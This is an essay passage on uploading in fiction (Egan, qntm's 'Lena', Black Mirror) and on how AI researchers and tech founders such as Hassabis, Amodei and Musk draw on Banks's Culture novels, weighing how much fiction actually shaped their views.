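A Copy that can't bear its life can end it through a menu that shows a cartoon parachutist. People call this "baling out". Durham knows that about 98 per cent of Copies come from people who were very old or dying, and that 15 per cent of these choose to stop, usually within hours. Every Copy of a young and healthy person has done so. Egan made these figures up, but they make some sense, because a Copy whose alternative was death has less to regret than one whose original is still alive and healthy.

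Copies have no legal rights, and the parachute exists only because international software standards require it. Durham's four earlier Copies all used it, and he reran each one hundreds of times with small changes to its surroundings, hoping to find a version that would stay. When the fifth pulls the lever, it comes off in his hand. Inside the parachute he finds a polite note from his original, who has paid somebody to disable it. The Copy knows he could never have done this to anyone else, but he can imagine how his original came to think of it as self-control, and he is ashamed.

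Peer, one of the poor Copies, was once a man called David Hawthorne. He responds to being a Copy quite differently, by following a philosophy called Solipsist Nation. Its adherents stop pretending to be human, cut their ties to the outside world and treat their own minds as material to work on. Software gives Peer a new passion from time to time, and he throws himself into it. When the passion is woodturning, he makes well over a hundred thousand table legs. By the end he has given up the idea that one lasting person connects all these passions.

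Solipsist Nation suits a poor Copy rather well, because if he takes no interest in the outside world, it hardly matters how far he lags behind it. Farnell criticizes Peer's philosophy as an escape from moral concerns and from the independent reality of other people. That is fair, though Peer had few other ways to be content. A program ensures that he really does love making table legs, and readers might find this either the most appealing thing in the novel or the most dreadful.

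### The dust theory

Durham wants a Copy to stay so he can test an idea. Suppose a computer runs a Copy by calculating his brain states one after another, thousands for every second he experiences. The Copy won't notice if the computer stops for a year between two states, or if one state is calculated in Tokyo and the next in Toronto, because the next state contains the same memories as it would have otherwise. Durham then has the computer calculate the states in the wrong order, with the end of a ten-second stretch before the middle, while the Copy counts to ten. The Copy still experiences the numbers in the usual order. The time, place and order of the calculations don't seem to matter to him. His experience apparently holds together because of the pattern in the states themselves, each of which contains memories that fit the one before.

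Durham then sees no reason why a computer should have to produce the states, if they can be scattered across the planet and shuffled in time. Any events in the universe would do, however far apart, as long as someone could in principle match them to the right states in the right order. He calls these events dust. He thinks there is enough dust, and enough ways to arrange it, to contain a next moment for every possible mind and a whole world for that mind to live in. Egan compares this to a cosmic anagram, and made the chapter headings anagrams of the title.

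If Durham is right, switching off a Copy can't kill it, because its next moment already exists somewhere in the dust. His refuge is supposed to rely on this. He will start a simulated universe on real computers, run it long enough to establish its laws and inhabitants, and then turn it off, and his customers will carry on without any hardware. The computer's speed would also stop mattering, so Peer, who stows away, could live even if it executed only one instruction per millennium.

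Some readers object that one state of mind has to cause the next. In *The Dust Theory*, his 2007 answers to readers' questions, Egan replies that this assumes what the theory denies, since the theory treats causality as nothing more than correlation between states. His reply keeps the theory consistent but gives no reason to believe it. Changing one state in a computer would change the states that follow, but changing one event in the dust would leave the others as they were, because they only happened to fit. Someone who thinks consciousness needs the kind of connection found in the computer can accept everything Durham observes and still reject his conclusion.

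Egan also admits that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state depends entirely on his initial state, so he was always going to report an uninterrupted count. In the novel, the Copy realises this but goes ahead in case something surprises him. The jump forward in time is a cheat, because a computer almost certainly could not reach the state at ten seconds without first calculating thousands of states in between. A reader told Egan about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip enormous numbers of steps in a simple simulated world called the Game of Life, but he doubts that anything similar would work for a human body. Durham could instead have calculated the missing states in some very obscure code. Egan left this out because he thought the idea was already complicated enough and that many readers would give up.

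Asked how seriously he takes the dust theory, Egan answers, "Not very seriously". He has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but he thinks the world provides strong evidence against it. If every arrangement of dust that contains an observer is real, far more observers should see chaos around them than uniform physical laws. Yet people who drop a cup see it fall every time, which would be astonishingly lucky if the theory were true. Geoff Smith had made the same argument on the Extropians' mailing list in April 2000, adding that he hoped for a disproof.

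I think most readers can check this reasoning for themselves, but it requires some way of counting the arrangements, which is awkward if there are infinitely many.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *getting over dust theory* suggests that lawful worlds might contain more observers, which would weaken the objection. The commenter adds that there is a practical reason to ignore scattered minds, since nobody could ever interact with one. That is little comfort to someone who fears being one, and the person who started the thread wrote that the theory was still haunting them more than a year after they read the novel.

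On the mailing list, Hal Finney was more bothered that Durham arrives at the theory through personal experience. Durham believes he has been a Copy many times, and that each time someone shut him down he woke up in a world with some other explanation for his memories. To prove he isn't mad, he starts his universe in a "Garden of Eden" state, one that its laws could never have produced from an earlier state. Anyone inside who traced history back to that state would know the universe began there. In 2009 Egan added that the mathematician Yair Glasner had found a flaw in this. Moore and Myhill proved that if a universe of this type has a state with no possible predecessor, it must also have two different states that lead to the same successor. Its inhabitants therefore can't always tell which past they had.

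Egan's biggest regret about Permutation City is the simulated planet that Durham's customers get, on which intelligent life evolves from microbes. He presented the planet as a wonder, and many readers presumably took it as one. He later decided that anyone who created such a world would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. He thinks the same objection may apply in reality if people try to breed AI by evolution.

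### Growing up in a polis

*Diaspora* begins in 2975, when most of the life in the solar system is software. It lives in polises, computer systems that each house a whole society of citizens. The novel's first chapter, *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), describes how Konishi polis, two hundred metres beneath the Siberian tundra, creates Yatima, a citizen who has no parents and was not copied from a human.

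In Diaspora, citizens grow from a mind seed, a digital genome of a billion short instructions. The software that makes them, the conceptory, has a record of which instructions every mind needs and which can vary harmlessly. For an orphan, it also picks a thousand untried instructions to find out what they do. The seed copies itself throughout a block of memory, and the copies build networks much as chemical signals shape an embryo. The young mind browses a library, learns to recognise lions, and acquires ten thousand words within about eight minutes of outside time, all before it knows that it exists.

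The orphan becomes self-aware while playing with three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca. They name themselves and point at a fourth figure, whose movements the orphan can always predict. The orphan gradually builds a model of what each of the four believes. It then finds that its model of the fourth figure's mind is its own mind, and the orphan, Yatima, says, "I know what I'm thinking." The conceptory has by now checked for self-awareness 5,023 times. This time the orphan passes and becomes a citizen.

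From then on, nobody may alter Yatima's mind without consent. Konishi's founders built this rule into the deepest level of the system, so it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. The drawback is that a citizen who goes mad may be too confused to authorise help or choose death, and could suffer for thousands of years. The conceptory therefore monitors each orphan closely and stops the process at the first sign of trouble, before there is a citizen to protect. Durham's Copy lacks Yatima's rights, but a citizen who went mad could end up just as trapped as he is.

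Citizens can also run outlooks, programs that adjust a mind to hold a chosen set of values and tastes. A citizen might run one for an hour to appreciate a work of art, or for centuries to keep their current values from drifting. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*, gives the example of deciding to really love maths for a while. He says this raises the existentialists' question in its purest form. If I can choose what to value, I need a reason to choose one thing over another, and I can find that reason only in my present values. An outlook could also include a strong wish to keep running it, so a citizen who tried one out of curiosity might never want to stop.

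People who still have biological bodies are called fleshers. Some, the statics, keep the genes that evolution gave them, while the exuberants have changed theirs, as *culture war bridgers* explains. According to Publishers Weekly's *Diaspora*, the changes have left fleshers struggling to communicate with one another. One group, the dream apes, has given up speech altogether. Gleisner robots are software minds that insist on having bodies and living at the same pace as the physical world. Citizens think hundreds of times faster, so the lions in live pictures of the savanna seem frozen to the orphan. This reverses Egan's earlier novel, where the uploaded were the slow ones.

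### How the plot favours the uploaded

On Yatima's first outing, the gleisners nudge away an asteroid that might one day have hit the Earth. Inoshiro remarks cheerfully that the fleshers would have died in pain in an impact, but that Konishi's citizens have backups all over the solar system.

Twenty-one years later, in Egan's synopsis, two nearby neutron stars are about to collide, seven million years earlier than predicted, and bathe the Earth in gamma rays. Yatima and Inoshiro borrow robot bodies and go to warn the fleshers of Atlanta, who respond with suspicion and disbelief. Some fleshers escape, including some who agree to be uploaded, but the gamma rays ravage the Earth. The survivors send a thousand polises into space to find out what went wrong.

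The disaster Egan chose for Diaspora makes having a body look like a bad choice, because gamma rays kill plants and animals but spare a computer deep underground. The citizens are right about the danger, and the fleshers who distrust them are wrong. We also see most of this through Yatima, who grew up in a polis and never had to give up a body. A different author might have had a software fault spread through every polis and leave the fleshers unharmed. Egan had already written about uploaded people who feared losing their electricity supply.

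Diaspora does contain a real argument for uploading. Someone with backups in many places can survive a catastrophe that destroys any one of them, and over a long enough time some catastrophe is likely. But the argument doesn't depend on the novel's neutron stars, and their early collision in the story doesn't make a real catastrophe more probable. The argument also concerns only how long uploaded people would last, not whether they would enjoy it.

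*Diaspora* isn't simply an advertisement for uploaded life. Atlanta is thriving before the disaster, and the polises later face a danger of their own. Near the end, Yatima's friend Paolo decides to die because he has done everything he came to do, which he calls completion. When he briefly takes on a human form, he begins to tremble and sweat, so he changes back and feels better. A critical essay in *The New Atlantis* objects that Paolo treats novelty as the only reason to live. It argues that bodies delight in repetition, and that Paolo overrules his as a Stoic would. His body's fear is not obviously wiser than his mind's calm, but it is striking that he has to give up the human form to stay calm about dying.

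### What both books take for granted

Both novels depend on computations being conscious and on a copy counting as survival, at least for the people who upload to live longer. Egan makes the first assumption easy to accept by narrating from a Copy's point of view. In *Permutation City*, a reader who has shared the experiences of Durham's Copy for several pages takes it for granted that he has feelings. Farnell quotes a line from the novel saying, roughly, that no human could ever have absolute proof of a Copy's sentience, but that it was self-evident to the Copy. That is true of any conscious Copy, but a program without experiences could also claim that its sentience was self-evident.

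Philosophers who think a computation could be conscious usually argue that what matters in a brain is how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Moravec illustrates this with a surgeon who replaces a patient's neurons with programs, a clump at a time. If the patient's experience faded during the operation, he would be going numb while sincerely insisting that he felt fine, which is hard to believe. The essay on Moravec in The New Atlantis grants that his premise might at first seem reasonable, since thousands of neurons die every day without our noticing. Opponents reply that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. John Searle imagined a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding a word. Others hold that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the machine, so an ordinary computer might simulate a brain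 perfectly and feel nothing. Defenders answer that simulated arithmetic is still arithmetic, and that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like fire. The patient's report can't settle the question, and neither can Durham's experiments, because the programs would make the subject say "no difference" whether or not he was still conscious.

The argument that people survive uploading relies on Moravec's pattern identity, which gets some support from the fact that people outlast the atoms in their bodies. The argument against is clearest when the original is still alive. Two Durhams can't both be the one man who walked into the clinic, and if he is still on the trolley after the scan, the copy seems to be somebody else. People who believe that a person is a living organism would say the same even if he died during the scan. Derek Parfit suggested a middle position, that strict identity may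 matter less than we think and that having a continuation with one's memories and aims could be about as good as surviving. Egan's characters are unsure themselves. Durham prepared for the scan by dwelling on the fact that some version of him would still be outside, but this didn't help the version that woke up inside.

Some people also doubt that a brain scan would capture enough of a person. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *uploads are impossible* thinks large parts of the personality are stored in the body. Egan's Copies partly meet this objection, since they have simulated guts and glands. Another participant points out that "uploads are impossible", "uploading willing people is bad" and "uploading people by force is bad" are separate claims. The darker stories are mostly about forced uploading, and they are frightening only if uploading is possible.

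### The same technology as a nightmare

"Lena" (2021), by qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about a computer file, a scan of the brain of Miguel Acevedo. He is a neurology graduate who volunteers in 2031 and becomes the first person whose upload runs without crashing. For years, researchers ask his permission before they copy the file. Then it leaks, and the courts decide that he has no right to control it. By the time of the article, the copies have lived more than 152 billion years in total, most of it at work. They are popular because Acevedo was scanned when being uploaded was exciting, so they wake up pleased and ready to help. Most later uploads wake in terror, and the article mentions standard procedures for making them cooperate without explaining them.

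The title refers to Lenna Forsén, whose photograph engineers used for decades to test image-processing software, eventually against her wishes. qntm later wrote a follow-up, "'Lena' isn't about uploading", which argues that people already treat whole groups of other people this way. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion of the follow-up, one reader admitted missing the point, and another said the uploading was far-fetched but the inhumanity was not.

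The British television series *Black Mirror* has used uploading for both purposes. In "San Junipero" (2016), old people visit a simulated seaside town for a few hours a week, young again, and may move there permanently when they die. Yorkie, who has been paralysed since a car crash at twenty-one, falls in love there with Kelly. Kelly is dying and doesn't plan to move there, because her daughter never had the chance and her husband turned it down. She changes her mind, and the two drive off together into the sunset. The final shots show a robot arm tending rows of blinking lights in a company's server room.

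In "White Christmas" (2014), a woman has a copy made of herself to run her house. The copy refuses, so a technician speeds up her time and makes her spend six months alone with nothing to do, while only a few seconds pass for him. After that she does the housework. Later the police trick the copy of a murder suspect into confessing, and an officer leaves him running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute, with the same pop song playing. In "Black Museum" (2017), a man has his comatose wife's mind moved into his own head, tires of her and has her transferred to a toy monkey that can say only two sentences. The museum's owner also keeps the upload of an executed prisoner. Visitors can electrocute him again and take home a souvenir containing a copy of him in agony.

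| Story | Who controls the hardware | Who may copy or delete a mind | Whose viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City* | Commercial owners, and the richest Copies | The original can make and rerun Copies; a Copy can end its run unless someone disables the option | Copies and living people |
| *Diaspora* | The polis, under rules that bar interference | The citizen | Mostly citizens |
| "Lena" | Anyone who has the file | Anyone who has the file | An encyclopedia |
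| "San Junipero" | A company | Residents can choose to end; the company's powers go unmentioned | Two women who choose to stay |
| "White Christmas" | Customers and the police | Customers and the police | Matt, and copies in his power |
| "Black Museum" | A museum owner | Mostly the owner | A visitor with a grudge |

### What makes people approve or recoil

A story's viewpoint affects whether uploading seems desirable less than one might expect. "San Junipero" and "White Christmas" both let us share the uploads' experience, but uploading seems appealing in the first and horrifying in the second. "Lena" never shows what the uploaded Acevedo feels, yet it is as disturbing as any of these stories. Telling a story from an upload's viewpoint persuades us that the upload is conscious, and can then make either its happiness or its misery more vivid.

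Who owns the hardware doesn't determine whether a story makes uploaded life look desirable either. A company runs San Junipero, and it could presumably raise its prices, go bankrupt or sell copies of Yorkie to appliance makers, but nobody in the episode worries about this. A single scene of the company doing any of these things would make life in San Junipero look much less appealing.

Control over copying and deletion best fits the pattern of which uploaded lives seem attractive. They seem attractive when uploaded people can decide whether to continue, as in San Junipero and Konishi, and horrible when someone else decides. *Permutation City* comes close to a controlled comparison. Durham's Copy has the same room, sunshine and breakfast before and after he pulls the lever that should let him end his simulated life, but once it comes off in his hand, he is trapped there.

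Still, these are six stories, and they differ in many ways at once. Yorkie escapes a paralysed body and has friends and dancing, whereas the copy in "White Christmas" is kept in an empty white room while the woman she was copied from enjoys life outside. Giving the copy the right to stop would make her situation less cruel, but not desirable. Separating these influences would require giving different readers versions of one story that differ in a single respect. Only asking science fiction readers whether they approve of uploading can't do this, because *Diaspora* and "Lena" both count as science fiction.

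Readers may also judge a future differently from its author. In the MetaFilter discussion, Charles Stross wrote that he gets fan mail from people who think *Accelerando* describes a utopia. He pointed out that by the end of the novel, 99.9 per cent of humanity is extinct and the survivors are living "like rats in the walls". He said that these readers were almost all technology enthusiasts who had swallowed Silicon Valley's ideology. They may have read carelessly, or they may have noticed the extinction and expected to be among the survivors.

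## What AI researchers and founders say they took from fiction

The people who sent Stross fan mail chose to write, so their letters are weak evidence of how most readers took *Accelerando* and no evidence of whether anyone acted on it. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about the books they read for pleasure. *What AI researchers read*, which they call a pilot study, combines these interviews with evidence already published by others.

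### Twenty researchers and their books

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found six ways literature matters to AI researchers. It can affect whether they enter the field and what they work on. It gives colleagues something in common and helps them explain their work to others. They also use it to think about ethics and to imagine the societies their research could lead to.

*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022), a shorter account of the study, gives some of the answers. One researcher said Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, a real version of Asimov's robot psychologist Susan Calvin. If that memory is accurate, fiction influenced the researcher's choice of career. The effects on the research itself sound smaller. A man who works on network technology said William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, a 1984 novel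 about hackers in cyberspace, gave his team no research ideas but did make them think about a cooler interface. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotions, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave.

Some of the works researchers used to think about ethics were not about machines. One researcher found that Andrei Tarkovsky's films offered something on the nature of minds that philosophy didn't, and another credited *Madame Bovary* with helping to develop an ethical self-consciousness. Discussions of future societies drew mostly on science fiction, including Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars. But one person also suggested a real group as a model for life after work, the Bloomsbury writers and artists of early twentieth-century London, although they had servants to do what machines do in the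 Culture.

Two communal areas at a major British AI research centre are named after Asimov and Banks. One researcher took this to mean she should read them. Room names can therefore lead people to read an author, whatever the person who chose the names believed about the future. Dillon also sees a risk that shared books can make people who haven't read them feel they don't belong. The interviews suggest that the field's most widely shared stories are mainly by white Anglo-American men.

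The six categories show that these kinds of influence occur, at least in the researchers' own opinion, but not how common each one is. Even if half of twenty randomly chosen researchers had named Banks, the true share among all British AI researchers could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Interviewing people about the books in their lives also encourages them to find uses for those books. A researcher who loves Christie and is good at reading people will naturally connect the two, but might have been just as good at it without her.

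Dillon thinks claims of direct influence are rare and often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people like to say. She asks for larger qualitative and quantitative studies that would cover other media, other kinds of people and other sciences. Much of the writing since then has instead been about a handful of executives, who are easier to quote and have much more power.

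### Hassabis and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has praised the Culture series more warmly than most. Boucher and McAvan, in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote him calling it "brilliant", "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can. In a September 2019 episode of the company's podcast (DeepMind, 2019), he described the books as showing how the universe would look after humanity had built AI and was living alongside it.

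Hassabis's phrase "best picture" could mean that Banks's picture is the most detailed, the most likely to come true, or the one he would most like to come true. The podcast remark sounds like a forecast, but he presumably doesn't expect anyone to build Banks's Orbitals. I think he most likely hopes for something like the Culture and considers it achievable. The books could have given him that hope, but he would need other reasons to think it achievable.

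He could have read the Culture novels early enough for them to be "formative", since the first appeared in 1987, when he was about eleven. But he had other influences at that age. In a conversation published by Stanford GSB (2026), he said that he probably read too much science fiction as a teenager, then mentioned *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's nonfiction book about minds and self-reference, and biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. He said all of these inspired him to try to understand the world deeply. He was also a very strong chess player and was making computer games by the early 1990s. Given these other influences and interests, he might well have ended up in AI without Banks.

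Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has been warier of science fiction. In "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay about what could go well with AI, he says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He complains that people who discuss radical AI futures often talk about uploaded minds and space travel in a tone that makes their claims seem unreal, and that this tone carries unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

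At the end of the same essay, Amodei turns to *The Player of Games*, whose hero beats the emperor of a brutal society at the game on which the empire is based by playing in the spirit of the Culture. Amodei takes this as an illustration of his view that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". He argues that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy appeal to nearly everyone, so many small decisions add up in their favour. He then presents AI as a way to reach that outcome sooner. Boucher and McAvan instead report his reason as being that the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence.

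The two passages are consistent, since a writer can object to a science-fictional tone and still like a particular novel. Amodei makes his case about medicine, poverty and democracy before he mentions Banks, and that case doesn't depend on the novel. He had also helped to found Anthropic three years before the essay. The essay is therefore good evidence of how he uses Banks to express a belief, but it provides little evidence of where he got it.

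The novel is also an odd choice for this purpose. Special Circumstances, the Culture's dirty-tricks branch, manoeuvres the hero into going, and when somebody shoots at him, the branch's drone reflects the shot and kills the emperor. Boucher and McAvan call the whole thing a trick. A reader could conclude either that decent values win in the end or that they win when a superintelligence cheats for them.

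### Musk's reading recommendations

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has mentioned Banks more often than any other founder. In 2018 he called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks describes best. Nautilus reports that SpaceX named three of the floating platforms where its rockets land after Banks's starships. According to The Freethinker, Musk originally wanted to call the brain implant made by his company Neuralink the Neural Lace, after a device in the novels.

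Musk has also recommended Banks's Culture books as a guide to what is coming. At a technology conference in Paris, a student asked him whether he worried about losing his own job to AI. According to the transcript in Language Log's *The future of AI* (2024), he replied that probably none of us will have a job, but that in the benign scenario, which he considered about 80 per cent likely, everyone will have a "universal high income" and work only as a hobby. He then called the Culture books the "most accurate portrayal" of a future with superintelligence. In a post on X, quoted by the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias in *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'*, he promised a penthouse for everyone who wants one and again referred readers to Banks.

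Musk repeated the recommendation in July 2026 in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). At the time, he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and money to be irrelevant by 2036. He compared work to growing vegetables, which is optional for anyone with a shop nearby.

In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that Musk explicitly acknowledged in this interview that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from the novelist Iain M. Banks. The transcript doesn't quite support that. Musk made most of these predictions in the first few minutes. About half an hour later, he suggested Banks's Culture books to people who wanted a sense of the future, as the best vision of it he had read. He didn't say how he had arrived at his own ideas. They resemble the Culture enough that Ferguson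 may be partly right, but he is inferring the influence. One difference is that Musk wants the Treasury to send people cheques, while the Culture doesn't use money.

Musk's views about risk are harder to trace to Banks. He already admired the novels in 2018, yet in 2023 he signed a public letter asking for a slowdown in AI. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that a year before he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He explained that he had since chosen to be optimistic, join in and enjoy it, because he couldn't see any way to stop AI and every attempt to steer it seemed to speed it up. For instance, he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, which he considered the current leader.

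None of this reasoning involves the Culture, and Musk had known the books throughout, so reading them can't by itself explain why he changed his mind. They may have made it easier for him to picture a pleasant outcome once he had given up on preventing superintelligence. The Economist's *Elon Musk’s vision of the future* offers the simpler explanation that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies make the AI and the robots.

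When Minton Beddoes asked Musk about Mars, he said that *Star Wars* may have had "a profound effect" on him. It was the first film he saw in a cinema, at about six years old, and he thought it was the greatest thing he had ever seen. She asked whether his life had been about making that happen, and he said yes, though he hadn't expected it to be when he was young. Nautilus explains the names of the landing platforms as a tribute to Banks's part in getting Musk interested in space, but by Musk's own account, that interest may have begun earlier, with *Star Wars*.

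### Favourites, book clubs and borrowed names

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the Culture "a huge personal favourite" when his company was planning a television series based on it, which gave him a reason to praise the books. Diário de Notícias reports that Banks's Orbitals influenced his plans for Blue Origin, his space company, but doesn't give an occasion when he said so. When Bezos presented those plans in 2019, he credited the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who had designed large rotating habitats in the 1970s, well before the first Culture novel.

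Mark Zuckerberg picked Banks's *The Player of Games* for his online book club in 2015, and introduced it as a change of pace after a run of social science. In their abstract, Boucher and McAvan list OpenAI's Sam Altman among the billionaires who have declared a preference for Banks, but their article shows only that commentators associate his vision with the Culture. According to Diário de Notícias, Altman cites Banks "implicitly", but that description could apply to anyone who hopes for abundance.

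The same people have many other favourites, so a critic can find a novel to fit almost any theory about Silicon Valley. Nautilus lists Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* as a favourite of Bill Gates and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* as a favourite of the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Boucher and McAvan add Robinson's Mars books and another Heinlein novel to Musk's favourites, and list Asimov, Heinlein, Stephenson and Tolkien as favourites of the investor Peter Thiel.

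### Yudkowsky's page of Vinge

Yudkowsky traced his interest in the Singularity to one page of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which he read as a teenager in 1996. The page is Vinge's commentary on his own early story about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence. Vinge explains why he never wrote the obvious sequel about an enhanced human, and says that extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than ours exist, which Yudkowsky thought was right.

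This resembles Fehlinger's account of his own reading. Yudkowsky would probably never have opened the book if it hadn't been science fiction, but he said the author's argument was what convinced him. A survey would count him as a science fiction reader whether the fiction or the argument had convinced him.

Yudkowsky used Egan's fiction differently. "Complex Novelty", another post in his Fun Theory series, starts from Peer and his table legs in *Permutation City*. Yudkowsky presents this as a future to avoid and uses it to argue that a good future requires complex novelty. Elsewhere he warns people not to treat stories as evidence, but here he needs only an example, and the scene works as one because readers can consult their own reactions to it. The post doesn't show whether Egan gave him the opinion or only a memorable way to express it.

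### Warnings taken as plans

Stross thinks science fiction has influenced these people far too much. In a 2023 article that Boucher and McAvan quote, he argues that Silicon Valley's billionaires grew up on classic American science fiction and are now trying to make it come true, along with its dangerous politics. He repeats a well-known joke in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a company then announces that it has finally built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. He thinks the billionaires have mistaken such warnings for plans, and that the rest of us have no control over where they take us.

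In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed his company Meta, after the metaverse, a word from *Snow Crash*. In that novel, people escape into a virtual world from an America that has largely fallen apart. Few readers would want everything in that future. But Facebook had bought a maker of virtual reality headsets in 2014, so the company may have taken only a name from the novel for a business it was already in. Someone could also like the virtual reality in a story, dislike the collapse of the government, and think that the first doesn't cause the second.

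While Stross thinks technology leaders miss the warnings in science fiction, the journalist Sam Freedman, whom Boucher and McAvan also quote, thinks they believe them too much. In his view, they take the grim cities of 1980s and 1990s science fiction as prophecies of a world they must escape. Both theories could be true, of different people. But if building a novel's gadgets and fleeing from its setting both count as signs of its influence, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a billionaire wasn't influenced.

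Stross's criticism also fits the Culture novels badly. Banks wrote the Culture as his own utopia rather than as a warning, so readers who want a future like it are not misreading his intent.

### The Culture as an excuse

Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, therefore need a subtler complaint. They think the industry expects AGI to arrive first and disrupt a great many jobs, and superintelligence to come later and bring abundance. Boucher and McAvan themselves doubt that machines will permanently replace mental work, but they expect AI to make it much cheaper and cause a lot of hardship. People who have to defend this need an attractive picture of what comes afterwards, and the Culture provides one. Boucher and McAvan argue that this picture makes rule by superintelligence look like a gift, when it also means the end of democratic control.

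They consider Special Circumstances the most revealing part. It lies and kills on behalf of a society that abhors both, because the results are supposed to be good. They compare this to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's theory that the real sovereign is whoever can suspend the normal rules in an emergency. In their reading, Banks is ironic about Special Circumstances and leaves the reader to judge it, but readers in the technology industry miss this and take it as permission for a clever few to manipulate everyone else for their own good.

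The paper makes a good case that somebody could use the Culture this way, but gives much thinner evidence that anybody does. None of the remarks it quotes from Musk, Hassabis or Amodei mentions Special Circumstances. Its boldest claim is about Musk's family office, Excession, named after the novel in which a mysterious object from a superior civilisation turns up and outclasses even the Minds. The paper concludes that Musk sees himself as the superior intellect, manipulating both the machines and the president of the United States towards a goal that only he can see. The name is weak evidence for this, since he might just have liked the book or the word.

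They are more cautious about cause and effect than this passage suggests. They deny that science fiction strictly determined what technology leaders believe, or that the leaders are simply trying to turn fiction into fact. They see Banks's fiction as a ready-made vision that people can use to justify something, and they expect the fashion for it to pass.

A common reply to critics is that a leader may cite a novel long after choosing the goal. Amodei's essay is a plausible example. This reply is a problem for Stross, who thinks the books came first and the plans followed. It does little to weaken Boucher and McAvan's view, because a novel can serve as an excuse even if a leader thinks of it afterwards. Andrew Usher, a commenter at Language Log, took a similar view, suggesting that people like Musk bring up such utopias mostly to deflect criticism and that this doesn't reveal what Musk really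 thinks.

We would have to look at the audience to find out whether the excuse works. Minton Beddoes had started reading *Excession* because of Musk. She told him that she didn't find its future very appealing because she didn't think the humans in it had any agency. "They have agency," Musk said, and when she called it minimal compared with that of the Minds, he added, "In their small way." Ferguson also knows the novels, and he finds them cartoonish and their central assumptions very unlikely. Neither became more favourable to rule by machines, but two sceptical journalists aren't a fair sample of the public.

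### Liking the setting without the politics

Many critics are puzzled that very rich men admire a socialist's utopia. When Minton Beddoes said that Banks was a socialist with a very different political philosophy, Musk answered that he wasn't sure he would "entirely agree with that". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* reports this as Musk insisting that Banks was not a socialist, which is firmer than what he said. He may have been disputing only the distance between Banks's politics and his own, though that would still be hard to defend. The Freethinker quotes a 2010 interview in which Banks was astonished to hear that some critics took the Culture for a libertarian ideal. He described its people as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" who distrust markets and greed.

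The Freethinker also suggests that a billionaire might answer that technology develops largely by its own logic, that free markets speed it up, and that competition is therefore the quickest way to a society so rich that nobody needs markets any more. Someone who believes this can want the society that Banks wanted and disagree with him only about how to reach it. Banks did little to rule this view out, since he resisted explaining how the Culture came about.

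I find this more convincing than the theory that they misunderstood the books. But Barbara Phillips Long asked in the comments at Language Log whether Musk would be satisfied with a world in which he was only as rich and powerful as everybody else. People in the Culture can't own companies or give orders to a Mind, so a founder who sincerely admires it is looking forward to losing his own power. Musk still has voting control of SpaceX, though he told The Economist that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself.

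### Which remarks are worth most

The value of this testimony depends on what it is used to prove. Naming a rocket platform after a ship in Banks's novels shows that someone likes Banks and expects other people to recognize the reference. This is very weak evidence of what that person believes, although, like the name on the common room, it may lead new people to read the books.

A recommendation is better evidence, because it ties a book to a view that the speaker holds now. When Musk calls the Culture the most accurate portrayal of a superintelligent future, he is talking about what is likely. His remark might change his listeners' expectations, whether or not the novels shaped his own. A novel cited in a written argument is more useful evidence still, since readers can check how much of the argument depends on it. Very little of Amodei's argument depends on the novel he cites.

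Only the people who remember choosing a career because of a book claim that it changed what they did. The robotics researcher who wanted to be Susan Calvin is therefore better evidence of that kind of influence than any of the rocket owners. But people tend to remember their past as a good story, and the researcher may have picked up Asimov because of an existing interest in machines. The same doubt applies to Hassabis's use of the word "formative".

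The choice of interviewees also biases this evidence. Journalists interview people who read Banks and went on to run an AI company, but not the far larger number who read him and went into other work, or the founders who never read novels. If half of all clever teenagers in the 1980s and 1990s read science fiction, then about half of today's AI founders would have read it even if it had no effect on anyone.

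The linguist Mark Liberman, who writes for Language Log and works outside the AI industry, read *Consider Phlebas* when it came out in 1987 and has been a fan ever since. He finds the Culture attractive and emotionally plausible, but he thinks the AI in the novels might take centuries or millennia to arrive, and in 2024 he was wondering whether the field was heading for another slump. He and Musk love the same books but have very different expectations about when such AI will arrive. This suggests that the novels did more to shape what each man would like than what he expects, or that both men already liked that kind of future and found the same author.

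### What would show that a book changed a decision

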